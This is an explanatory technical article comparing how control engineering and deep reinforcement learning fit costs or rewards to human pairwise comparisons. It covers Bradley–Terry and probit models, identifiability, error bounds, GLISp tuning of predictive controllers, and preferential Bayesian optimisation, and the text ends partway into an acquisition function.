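# Learning from pairwise comparisons in control engineering and in deep reinforcement learning

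## Costs, rewards and why people are asked to compare

Preference-based learning is a method for giving a machine its goal by having a person compare examples of its behaviour. The person looks at two recorded behaviours and says which is better. Using a few dozen to a few thousand such answers, a computer fits a function that assigns a number to any behaviour, so that preferred behaviours tend to get better numbers. Control engineers use the method to tune controllers, the devices they design to keep cars, aircraft and chemical plants running as intended. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, use it to train neural networks that play games, move simulated robots or answer questions.

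Optimal control traditionally begins with a mathematical model and an objective, while reinforcement learning emphasises learning through interaction and experience (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). The two fields still share much of their mathematics, and most terms in one have an equivalent in the other.

### Systems, states and feedback

Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* defines a dynamical system as one whose behaviour changes over time, often in response to something outside it. In a car, for example, speed climbs over several seconds after the driver presses the accelerator. The *state* of a system is the set of variables that sum up its past well enough to predict its future. Speed alone is nearly enough for a car on a straight road, while a planet's state is its position and velocity. The *input* is whatever the driver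 or a computer can set from outside, which for the car is the throttle.

If time runs in steps, a model of the system is a function $f$ that takes the present state $x_t$ and input $u_t$ and returns the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and inputs in one run of the system. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

A *controller* is the rule that sets the input. The simplest kind, called *open-loop* control, follows a timetable, such as throttle at 30 per cent for eight seconds, then 20 per cent. This may work well enough on a level road, but on a hill the car falls below the intended speed and nothing corrects it. Cruise control is *closed-loop*. It repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver asked for, and adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference. The disturbances it has to correct for come mainly from changes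 in the slope of the road, according to *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019).

Feedback of this sort can work well even when much about the system is unknown. Åström and Murray simulated a command to go from 25 to 30 metres per second for cars weighing between 1,000 and 3,000 kilograms. With the same control system, every car reached the new speed within about five seconds. However, closed loops are hard to reason about. Because the controller and the car affect each other, a small change to the rule can cause oscillation or other effects that nobody would guess from reading it.

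### Planning again at every step

Cruise control reacts to the present error. Many tasks, such as slowing down early for a queue of traffic, also require planning ahead. *Model predictive control* (MPC) does this, and engineers now consider it one of the most widely used methods in their field.

At each time step, the controller measures the current state and uses the model to predict the states that would follow from possible sequences of inputs over the next $N$ steps, called the *horizon*. A *cost* function assigns each predicted trajectory a number, where lower is better. An optimisation routine looks for the lowest-cost sequence that satisfies the *constraints*, such as the limits of the throttle or a minimum gap to the car in front. The controller applies only the first input of that sequence, then measures the state again and repeats the optimisation with the horizon moved one step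 forward.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that each plan on its own is open-loop, so the controller discards most of it and replans to take account of new measurements. They trace the method to chemical engineering in the 1970s. Engineers could write a chemical plant's hard safety limits, such as those on temperature, directly into the optimisation, and the processes were slow enough for the computers of the day to keep up. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second. If the horizon is too short, an obstacle may enter a fast car's plan too late for any permitted amount of braking to avoid it. Designers therefore often add a terminal cost, a penalty on the last predicted state that stands in for everything beyond the horizon.

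The usual cost is *quadratic*, meaning that it adds up squared quantities:

$$J = x_N^\top P x_N + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left( x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k \right).$$

Here $x$ measures how far the state is from its target, so $x = 0$ means the car is at exactly the target speed. The matrix $Q$ weights deviations from the target, $R$ weights the use of the input, and $P$ is the weight in the terminal cost. If $Q$ and $R$ are diagonal, each diagonal entry is the weight on one squared state variable or one squared input, and the designer gives larger entries to whatever matters more.

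A toy version shows the trade-off. Suppose the input changes the speed error directly, $e_{t+1} = e_t + u_t$, and the controller plans one step ahead, minimising $q\,e_{t+1}^2 + r\,u_t^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u_t = -\frac{q}{q+r}\, e_t.$$

Suppose the car is 5 metres per second too slow. With $q = r$, the controller makes up half the gap, 2.5 metres per second, in the first step, and half of what remains at each later step. With $q$ nine times $r$, it makes up 4.5 in the first step, and the passengers feel a lurch. With $r$ nine times $q$, it makes up only 0.5, and after ten steps the car is still 1.7 metres per second too slow. Multiplying both weights by ten changes none of this, because only their ratio matters.

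With one state variable and one input, a designer can find a good ratio by trying a few. The work grows quickly with the number of state variables and inputs. A system with six state variables and two inputs has 21 independent entries in a symmetric $Q$ and three in $R$, not counting the entries in $P$.

### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning deals with the same kind of loop, often without a model to plan with. At each step an agent, the part of the system that learns, receives an observation and sends back an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional setting, in which the environment also returns a number called the *reward* and the aim is to maximize the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. In control terms, an observation is a full or partial measurement of the state,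 an action is an input, and a reward is a cost with its sign changed. The reward for the toy car above could therefore be $-(q\,e^2 + r\,u^2)$ at each step.

A *policy* is a function from what the system observes to what it does next. Many policies give a probability to each possible action instead of naming one. Control engineers call such a function a closed-loop controller, and sometimes also a policy. The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning means that the policy is a neural network with many adjustable parameters.

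Training starts with a more or less arbitrary policy, which for the car would press the throttle at random. A computer runs the policy many times, usually in simulation, and records the rewards. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by higher total reward become more probable, and the cycle repeats. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated or real experience. The trained policy turns an observation into an action in a single evaluation, whereas MPC searches for an action while the system runs.

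The same description also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the user's prompt as the state and the model's whole response as the action, so the language model is the policy.

### When nobody can write the number down

Someone must supply MPC with a cost before it can plan, and reinforcement learning with a reward before it can train. Writing one down is fairly easy for holding a speed, much harder for a comfortable ride, and nearly impossible for some jobs. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would construct it. A designer can write a simpler reward that roughly matches the intention, but training may then produce behaviour that scores well on the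 formula and does not satisfy the designer.

Control engineers can find it hard to specify a cost function for two reasons. First, sometimes no explicit measure of good performance exists. In many industrial settings, such a measure may be difficult or impossible to obtain, and engineers may have only a human expert's qualitative judgement, according to *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025). Second, even an engineer who knows exactly what good behaviour looks like has to find weights that produce it. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the parameters of the cost often have no immediate relation to the closed-loop behaviour, because the controller replans at every step. Tuning therefore takes experience, or many rounds of adjusting the weights and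 watching the result.

These are separate problems. Automatic search can help with the second if the engineer can compute how good each result was, but it can't help when the first is also present.

Experts can usually recognise good behaviour when they see it, even if they cannot write a formula for it. For example, an operator can watch a recording of a start-up and say whether it was smooth. Control engineering and deep reinforcement learning both build on this ability, and the practical question is what to ask the expert for.

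### Demonstrations, grades and comparisons

One option is to ask an expert to demonstrate the task. The computer then either copies what the expert did (imitation learning) or works out a reward that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). This is sensible when the expert can do the task well, but not for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, which nobody can control skilfully by hand. The problem is milder for text, but Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to choose between two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

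Grading doesn't require skill at the task, since the expert only has to watch a run and give it a mark, say from 1 to 10. But the scale has to stay consistent. A rater who gives the fortieth run a 7 needs to remember what a 7 meant on the first, and two raters need to mean the same thing by it. A comparison requires neither, because the rater sees both runs and only has to decide which is better.

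The standard argument for comparisons is that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. This is partly an assumption, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes it as one when explaining why comparisons are widely used. Christiano and colleagues report some support from their own work, where comparisons were easier for people to give, though only in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people preferred. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which studies how to pick the best items from a larger set, reports that simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons. Comparisons do far better in that setting once only a few strong contenders remain and the task is to put them in order.

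Comparisons also do not always teach the computer more than numerical returns do. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites tests on Atari video games, from the same 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which neither kind of feedback consistently led to better play.

Asking people to compare is defensible because a comparison needs no fixed scale and no skill at the task, and is most useful between behaviours of similar quality, which tuning and training tend to produce once the obviously bad ones have gone. This is a narrower claim than that comparing is easier. Each answer also carries very little information, at most one bit if the expert must pick one of the two, so the expert has to give many answers.

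No person could give judgements often enough to steer a system directly, and using human judgements as the reward would be prohibitively expensive over the thousands of hours that training can take. Both fields therefore collect a limited number of comparisons, fit a score to them, and use that score in place of the person's judgement. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the probability of preferring one behaviour over another to the difference between their scores.

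### Where the two fields part

Both fields ask people nearly the same question but show them different things. El Hasnaouy and colleagues pair two trajectories only if both begin from the same initial state. Otherwise a car that starts at the target speed would beat any car that has to accelerate to it, regardless of how well either controller performed. Christiano and colleagues show one- or two-second clips cut from longer runs. The two clips generally begin from different states, so the person has to judge the behaviour together with the situation it started in.

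The two fields also use the learned score differently. Krupa and colleagues use it as the cost in a predictive controller, which minimises it at every time step while the system runs. In deep reinforcement learning, the score usually serves as the reward during training, and the trained policy then runs without it.

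## Fitting a score to comparisons by binary classification

Both fields fit the score in nearly the same way. Each compared pair becomes one example in a *binary classification* problem, the machine-learning task of sorting examples into two classes. The label is 1 if the person preferred the first behaviour and 0 if they preferred the second. The computer uses a scoring function to predict the probability that the label is 1, and adjusts the function until the predictions fit the recorded answers.

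### From scores to probabilities

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simple rule for contests between two items. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $w_i$, and it beats item $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $w_i = e^{s_i}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$ gives

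$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, or *sigmoid*, of the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player will beat another from the difference in their Elo points.

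The same formula follows from an assumption about how people choose. Suppose a person perceives each behaviour's score plus a random error, and picks the behaviour that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the choice probabilities above. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) credits this derivation to the economist Daniel McFadden. Under this assumption, people make more mistakes when two behaviours are almost equally good, which seems plausible.

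To fit the scores, let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable parameters of the scoring function, $p_\ell$ for the label of pair $\ell$, and $P_\ell$ for the predicted probability that $p_\ell = 1$. The model gave the recorded answer a probability of $P_\ell$ if the label is 1 and $1-P_\ell$ if it is 0. The best parameters make the product of these probabilities over all pairs as large as possible, or equivalently make the sum of their negative logarithms as small as possible. With an average in place of the sum and a penalty $r(\theta)$ added, the problem is

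$$\min_\theta \; r(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\Big[-p_\ell \log P_\ell - (1-p_\ell)\log(1-P_\ell)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the *cross-entropy loss*. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction, 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5, and much larger for a confident wrong one. The penalty, called a *regulariser*, discourages large parameters, which often come from fitting the quirks of a small dataset. Krupa and colleagues use the sum of squared parameters multiplied by one millionth. Christiano and colleagues also penalise squared parameters, but they hold back about 37 per cent of the comparisons and adjust the strength of the penalty until the loss on those is between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

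### The two formulas side by side

In the control papers, the score is the cost $J_\theta$ of a whole trajectory. El Hasnaouy and colleagues write the probability that a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(J_\theta(A)-J_\theta(B)\big)}.$$

Christiano and colleagues instead have a neural network $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to each observation and action, and they add up the rewards over a segment:

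$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A,a_t^A)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A,a_t^A)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^B,a_t^B)}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives $1/(1+\exp(\sum_t \hat r^B_t-\sum_t \hat r^A_t))$. If the cost of a segment is minus its summed reward, this is the control formula. Reinforcement-learning programmers, like the control engineers, describe the method as binary classification. *Preference Comparisons*, in the documentation of the open-source library imitation, calls the difference in returns the logit (the number that goes into the sigmoid).

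The match holds only if the cost is a sum over time steps. The usual quadratic cost is such a sum, but Krupa and colleagues allow any function of the trajectory that standard tools can fit, including a neural network that takes the whole trajectory as input. A predictive controller can use such a function because it scores complete plans. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms credit actions by the rewards that follow, so they work much better with a reward at every step.

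The scoring functions also differ in size. A quadratic cost for a small mechanical system has a few dozen parameters. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots is a neural network with two layers of 64 units. For language models, according to Liu and colleagues, engineers often take a whole pretrained model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. The simplest score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two behaviours' features. A quadratic cost is such a score, because it is linear in the entries of $Q$ and $R$.

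### Why each behaviour gets its own score

Someone who only wanted to predict the labels would probably feed both behaviours into one function $g(A,B)$, typically a neural network, and pass the output through the sigmoid, rather than use a difference of scores. This function is more flexible and can fit the labels at least as well. It can even represent a person who prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, which is impossible with single scores because if $A$ scores above $B$ and $B$ above $C$, then $A$ must score above $C$.

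Krupa and colleagues nevertheless chose the difference of two scores, because a predictive controller needs a cost for each plan and $g$ only rates a plan relative to a rival. An engineer could fix one rival and search for the plan that beats it most clearly, but another rival might produce another winner. With separate scores, the engineer can minimise the cost once, without choosing a rival, and find a plan that the fitted model rates at least as good as every other. Reinforcement learning needs separate scores too, since a reward is assigned to one behaviour, not to a pair.

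The restriction makes the model wrong if people's preferences really are cyclic. Li and Xu note that observed choices are not always transitive, and that a person may answer differently when shown the same pair again. The Bradley–Terry model treats all of this as random error, which is harmless if the inconsistencies are random. But a judge who looks mainly at smoothness in one pair and at speed in the next is not making random errors, and more data will not make the model right. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies this case, starting from whatever distribution of answers people produce without assuming that it follows the model.

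### A worked example

Take the toy car again, with its speed error written as $x$, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$. The error starts at $x_0=1$ and should reach 0. A run lasts two steps, and its cost is $q$ times the sum of squared states plus $r$ times the sum of squared inputs. Run A uses the inputs $-1$ and $0$, so it reaches the target at once with a hard push. Run B uses $-0.5$ and $-0.5$ and gets there gently in two steps. Their costs are

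$$J(A)=q+r,\qquad J(B)=1.25\,q+0.5\,r,$$

and the difference is $J(A)-J(B)=-0.25\,q+0.5\,r$.

Suppose the computer begins with $q=r=1$. The costs of A and B are then 2 and 1.75, and the predicted probability that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{0.25})=0.438$. If the person picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.438=0.826$.

The computer now changes $q$ and $r$ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The slope of the loss is $-0.25\times(1-0.438)=-0.14$ with respect to $q$ and $0.5\times(1-0.438)=0.28$ with respect to $r$. One gradient step of size 1 therefore gives $q=1.14$ and $r=0.72$, and the probability rises to 0.481. A second step gives $q=1.27$ and $r=0.46$, and the probability rises to 0.522, so the model now predicts the person's choice of speed over gentleness.

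Any $q$ greater than $2r$ predicts this label correctly, so this answer gives only a lower bound on $q/r$. Another answer can give an upper bound. Suppose run C uses the inputs $-0.75$ and $-0.25$. If the person prefers C to A, then $q$ must be less than $6r$, so $q/r$ is between 2 and 6. More comparisons between runs of intermediate speed would narrow the range.

With only the first label, $r$ drops to $-0.20$ at the fifth gradient step, which the label does not rule out. A controller minimising this cost would be rewarded for using large inputs. Krupa and colleagues prevent this by building $Q$ and $R$ from triangular matrices whose diagonal entries must be at least 0.01, which keeps the cost of any non-zero state or input positive.

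### What the labels cannot fix

The probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant, such as 10, to every score changes no prediction. In the worked example, both runs start at $x_0=1$, so the starting state adds $q$ to both costs and cancels in the difference. A quadratic cost fixes the constant by having no constant term, so a system resting at its target has zero cost. Christiano and colleagues instead shift the learned rewards to have an average of zero.

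In reinforcement learning, the offset can be a constant added to the reward at each step. If every clip has the same number of steps, the constant adds the same total to both clips in a comparison, so it cannot be inferred from the labels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ambiguity disappears if people can also compare fragments of different lengths, even an empty one, and there is unlimited data with logistic noise. The constant matters when a run can end early, because a positive reward per step favours staying alive and a negative one favours stopping. Christiano and colleagues made all their runs the same length for a different reason, which was that the endings would have given the computer information about the task.

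Whether the labels determine the scale of the weights depends on whether the person ever errs. Suppose they never do, and the computer has found $q=3$ and $r=1$, which satisfies both labels in the example. The predicted probability of the first label is 0.562. Multiplying both weights by 10 raises it to 0.924, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to almost 1. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. Statisticians call this *separation*. Li and Xu observe that the size of the estimate in such a direction then depends mainly on the strength of the regulariser, so we learn little about the person from it.

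If the person does err, the frequency of errors carries information about size. Say that over many showings the person picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, and C over A also 60 per cent of the time. The model then requires

$$0.25\,q-0.5\,r=\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.4}=0.405,\qquad 0.375\,r-0.0625\,q=0.405,$$

which has the single solution $q=5.68$, $r=2.03$. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Comparisons with logistic noise reveal how much better one behaviour is, while noiseless comparisons reveal only the order, so an imperfect judge can in principle teach the computer more than a perfect one. They stress that this relies heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on having unlimited data. It also gives the scores an odd unit. Doubling every score and doubling the size of the person's errors leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually fix the noise scale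 at one, and a more careless judge then appears as someone with smaller scores.

Multiplying a predictive controller's objective by a positive constant doesn't change its actions. Krupa and colleagues still require the first diagonal entry of $Q$ to be at least 1, partly to limit this freedom and partly because very small parameters cause numerical trouble. Reinforcement-learning algorithms are more sensitive to scale because they often add other terms to the reward, such as a bonus for trying varied actions. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games, and note that adjusting the learning rate and the bonus would have had the same effect. When engineers train a language model, they subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so doubling the reward has the same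 effect on the optimum as halving the penalty.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a correct ordering is enough when the score is used to pick the best of several sampled candidates, and proposes a plain classifier as an alternative to Bradley–Terry. A correct ordering is also enough for a predictive controller whose model has no randomness, but not for a policy that must choose between gambles. Suppose three outcomes have scores 0, 2 and 3, and the policy can either take the middle one for certain or toss a coin between the other two. The certain outcome is better, because the coin toss averages 1.5. If the scores are 0, 2 and 10, the order is the same but the coin toss is better, with an average of 5. Noiseless labels, which give only the order, could therefore be good enough for control engineering but not for deep reinforcement learning.

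### How people make mistakes

The logistic curve is one of several assumptions about error. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, tune robot controllers from comparisons and assume that the errors follow the normal distribution. If $f$ is the unknown quality of a controller's settings and $\sigma$ the size of the errors, the person prefers settings A with probability

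$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the *probit* model. Menn and colleagues combine it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions that gives both an estimate of $f$ and an uncertainty at every setting. Even with normal errors the yes-or-no answers rule out an exact calculation of that distribution, so they approximate it.

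Christiano and colleagues keep the logistic curve but assume a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which turns a predicted probability $P$ into $0.9P+0.05$. They reason that people make slips, such as pressing the wrong key, at some constant rate however obvious the answer is.

The three assumptions give these chances that the person picks the option with the worse score, once the probit curve has been rescaled to lie as close as possible to the logistic one:

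| Gap between scores | Logistic | Probit | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

For close comparisons, the choice between the logistic and probit models hardly matters and can be made for convenience. They differ when a label contradicts a large gap in scores. At a gap of 8, one such label adds a loss of 8.0 under the logistic model and 13.6 under the probit, but only 3.0 with the random-answer term, which is the most any label can add. One mistaken label on an obvious pair can therefore badly distort a probit fit, but it has little effect on a fit with the random-answer term. For labels from real people, including that term looks like the safest choice, at least when there are too few labels for mistakes to average out.

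Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, and record this as half a vote for each. The loss on such a pair is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on it moves the scores closer together. The researchers leave out any pair that the person cannot compare. In the control papers, the label is 1 if the first trajectory is preferable and 0 otherwise, so a tie would count as a vote for the second.

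The control papers also assume that the labels contain no errors. Krupa and colleagues describe the expert by a fixed preference function that always returns the same answer for the same pair. The sigmoid then serves as a smooth approximation to a yes-or-no prediction, which a computer can improve in small steps, rather than as a model of human error. El Hasnaouy and colleagues interpret a probability near 0.5 as uncertainty in the fitted model. Assuming error-free labels is correct when a formula supplies them, but is an idealisation when a human expert does. The loss in these papers has no upper limit, so an occasional mistaken answer can distort a cost fitted to a few dozen answers.

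### How accurate the fitted score is

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound on the error in the fitted parameters. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that the features are no longer than $L$ and the true weights $\theta^\star$ no longer than $B$ (as vectors), that the weights sum to zero, and that people's answers really follow the Bradley–Terry model. With $n$ comparisons, the estimate $\hat\theta$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

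$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}.$$

$C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that can be zero if the comparisons cover every direction. Ignoring $\lambda$, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Because of the factor $\gamma$, raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 30 times larger. When scores can be far apart, many answers are nearly certain in advance, so the computer learns little from them. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound for comparisons of whole trajectories that begin in the same state, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues pair their trajectories this way.

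The matrix $\Sigma$ on the left averages the product of each feature difference with itself over all the pairs, so the bound measures error only in directions that the comparisons tested. In the worked example, raising $q$ by 2 and $r$ by 1 does not change $J(A)-J(B)$. Comparing A with B any number of times therefore cannot reveal an error of that kind, though one comparison of A with C might.

Neither field quite meets the assumptions. In control engineering, a quadratic cost is linear in its weights, but positive weights cannot sum to zero. More seriously, no finite weights make the Bradley–Terry model match a noiseless expert. The noise assumption is more natural in deep reinforcement learning, but the network usually learns its features along with the weights, whereas Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed in their main results.

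Li and Xu remove one of the restrictions by fitting the score without a regulariser or a limit on the size of the parameters. They calculate how many answers are enough for a finite best fit to exist with high probability, and this number depends on which pairs the person sees. They still assume a score that is linear in its parameters, independent answers that follow the model, and a list of pairs fixed in advance. In both fields, however, researchers often choose the next pair based on earlier answers.

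Control's habit of pairing only runs with the same starting state need not prevent the parameters from being identified. Li and Xu show that parameters shared by all items, as $Q$ and $R$ are shared by all runs, can be identifiable if the feature differences are varied enough. If every run had a separate score instead, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, the comparisons would have to link all the runs, directly or through other runs, before the scores could share one scale. Pairing by starting state leaves runs with different starting states unlinked.

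A policy can perform badly even when the error in the fitted parameters is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which the bound holds, yet a policy that takes the action with the highest fitted score falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. This happens because the highest score can belong to an action that people rarely compared. A more cautious policy, which judges each action by the lowest value still consistent with the data, falls short by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the fitted parameters converged in both cases, but only the cautious policy improved.

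## Searching for controller settings by comparison

Control engineers used comparisons to tune controllers before they used them to fit costs to trajectories, and tuning is still the more common use. The engineer chooses the type of controller and leaves a few of its settings open. An expert watches the states and inputs in experiments with different settings and compares the results. The computer then fits a score that depends only on the settings. When the search ends, the engineer keeps the best settings and no longer needs the score.

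In the worked example above, one answer gave a lower bound on $q/r$ because the cost was a formula in the states and inputs. A search over settings has no such formula, so a result that a ratio of 10 beats a ratio of 0.1 only ranks those two ratios. The search algorithm has to estimate how all other ratios would perform by assuming that similar settings give similar results.

In return, the approach demands very little of the engineer, who does not even need to know the control law as long as there are parameters to change and effects to observe (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, 2026). The method can therefore tune a manufacturer's proprietary controller. The settings can include the weights in a predictive controller's cost function, the length of its horizon, and the time between measurements. The expert can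 take anything into account, such as how stable an artificial leg feels, without anyone having to express that feeling as a function of the leg's motion. According to Stenger and colleagues, such searches need far less experience than deep reinforcement learning because a well-chosen controller already solves most of the control problem before tuning starts.

However, every answer takes at least one new experiment, often on real hardware, so the main problem is choosing which settings to try next.

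### GLISp

Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, proposed the method that control engineers now call GLISp. The engineer gives a lower and an upper limit for each setting, and the computer picks a few starting combinations spread over that range. After the expert has compared the resulting experiments, the computer fits a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the unknown function that the expert seems to be minimising:

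$$\hat J(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\beta_k\,\phi\big(\epsilon\, d(\theta,\theta_k)\big),\qquad \phi(z)=\frac{1}{1+z^2}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a combination of settings, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ are the combinations tried so far, and $d$ is the squared distance between two combinations. Each term is a *radial basis function*, in this case a bump (or a dip, if $\beta_k$ is negative) centred on one of the combinations tried. The number $\epsilon$ controls how quickly the bumps fade with distance.

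The computer chooses the heights $\beta_k$ so that the surrogate agrees with the answers. If the expert preferred $\theta_i$ to $\theta_j$, it requires

$$\hat J(\theta_i)\le \hat J(\theta_j)-\sigma+s_{ij},\qquad s_{ij}\ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is a small margin and $s_{ij}$ is a slack that allows the surrogate to violate the answer at a price. Without the slack, an expert who contradicted themselves could leave the computer with no solution. For a tie, the two scores must lie within $\sigma$ of each other. Among all the surrogates that these conditions allow, the computer takes the one with the smallest weighted sum of slacks plus a penalty on the squared heights. This is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. There is no probability in it, but the price of contradicting an answer grows in proportion to the gap between the scores, much as the logistic loss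 does for large gaps.

The obvious next experiment is the minimum of the surrogate, but a search that always went there could settle near the first decent settings and never find better ones elsewhere. GLISp therefore adds a term that rewards distance from earlier experiments:

$$z(\theta)=\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{\sum_k 1/d(\theta,\theta_k)^2}\right),\qquad a(\theta)=\frac{\hat J(\theta)}{\Delta\hat J}-\delta\, z(\theta).$$

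The function $z$ is zero at every combination already tried and rises in the gaps between them. $\Delta\hat J$ is the range of the surrogate over the experiments so far, and $\delta$ sets how much the search explores. The next experiment uses the settings that minimise $a$.

For the toy car, let $\theta$ be the base-10 logarithm of $q/r$, with limits of $-2$ and 2. Suppose the expert has compared ratios of 0.1 and 10 and preferred 10. With $\epsilon=\sigma=1$ and a light penalty, the surrogate has a bump of height 0.53 at 0.1 and a dip of equal depth at 10. The next ratio to try is about 18 if $\delta=0$, about 21 if $\delta=0.3$, and the upper limit of 100 if $\delta=1$.

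The expert compares the new experiment with the best one so far, then the computer refits the surrogate and repeats the process. Fifty experiments need 49 comparisons. Occasionally the computer also resets $\epsilon$ to the value that best predicts answers left out of the fit.

Later versions keep this loop. In *C-GLISp* (2021), the expert also reports whether an experiment was feasible and whether it was satisfactory, and the computer fits a separate surrogate to each kind of report. *GLISp-r* (2022) adds a guarantee that the search converges.

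### A reactor and an overtaking car

In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) used GLISp to tune two simulated predictive controllers, with Zhu acting as the expert. Each search began with ten random combinations of settings and stopped after 50 experiments.

One controller ran a chemical reactor. It had to lower the concentration of a reactant from 8.56 to 2 kilogram-moles per cubic metre within two days, without large swings in the coolant temperature. The search by comparison covered three settings: the time between control steps, the horizon and the weight on changes in the input. It ended with a step of 0.31 hours and a horizon of 26 steps. As a benchmark, the researchers wrote a formula for good performance and used it in an automatic search, also with 50 experiments. That search ended with a step of 0.25 hours and the same horizon, and the reactor behaved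 similarly. However, writing the formula took several rounds of trial and error, which are not counted in the 50 experiments.

The other controller had five settings and drove a car at 50 kilometres per hour, overtaking a slower one. The expert wanted a steady speed, a safe gap, no violent steering and, above all, for the computer to finish each plan before the next was due. The winning settings had a time step of 0.085 seconds, and the slowest plan took 0.0808 seconds, so every plan finished in time. Computing time is not part of a trajectory, so a cost function fitted to trajectories would have missed the expert's first priority. The researchers also tried several times to write a formula for this task but could not find one that worked.

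Comparisons may therefore save some effort when the engineer can write a formula, without giving a better controller. The car trial gives stronger evidence for using comparisons, but it did not include a rival method. Both trials also relied on a single judge who knew the method well.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation* follows the same loop with a different surrogate. It models the unknown quality $f(\theta)$ as a Gaussian process, usually with the probit model for the expert's errors. The estimate of $f$ starts out the same everywhere, and a covariance function determines how closely the qualities of two combinations of settings are related, based on the distance between them. Each answer raises the estimate around the winning settings and lowers it around the losing ones. The computer approximates the updated distribution of $f$ by finding the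 most probable values at the settings tried so far and centring a normal distribution on them.

An *acquisition function* then picks the next pair. A common choice is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(\theta_A),f(\theta_B)\}\big].$$

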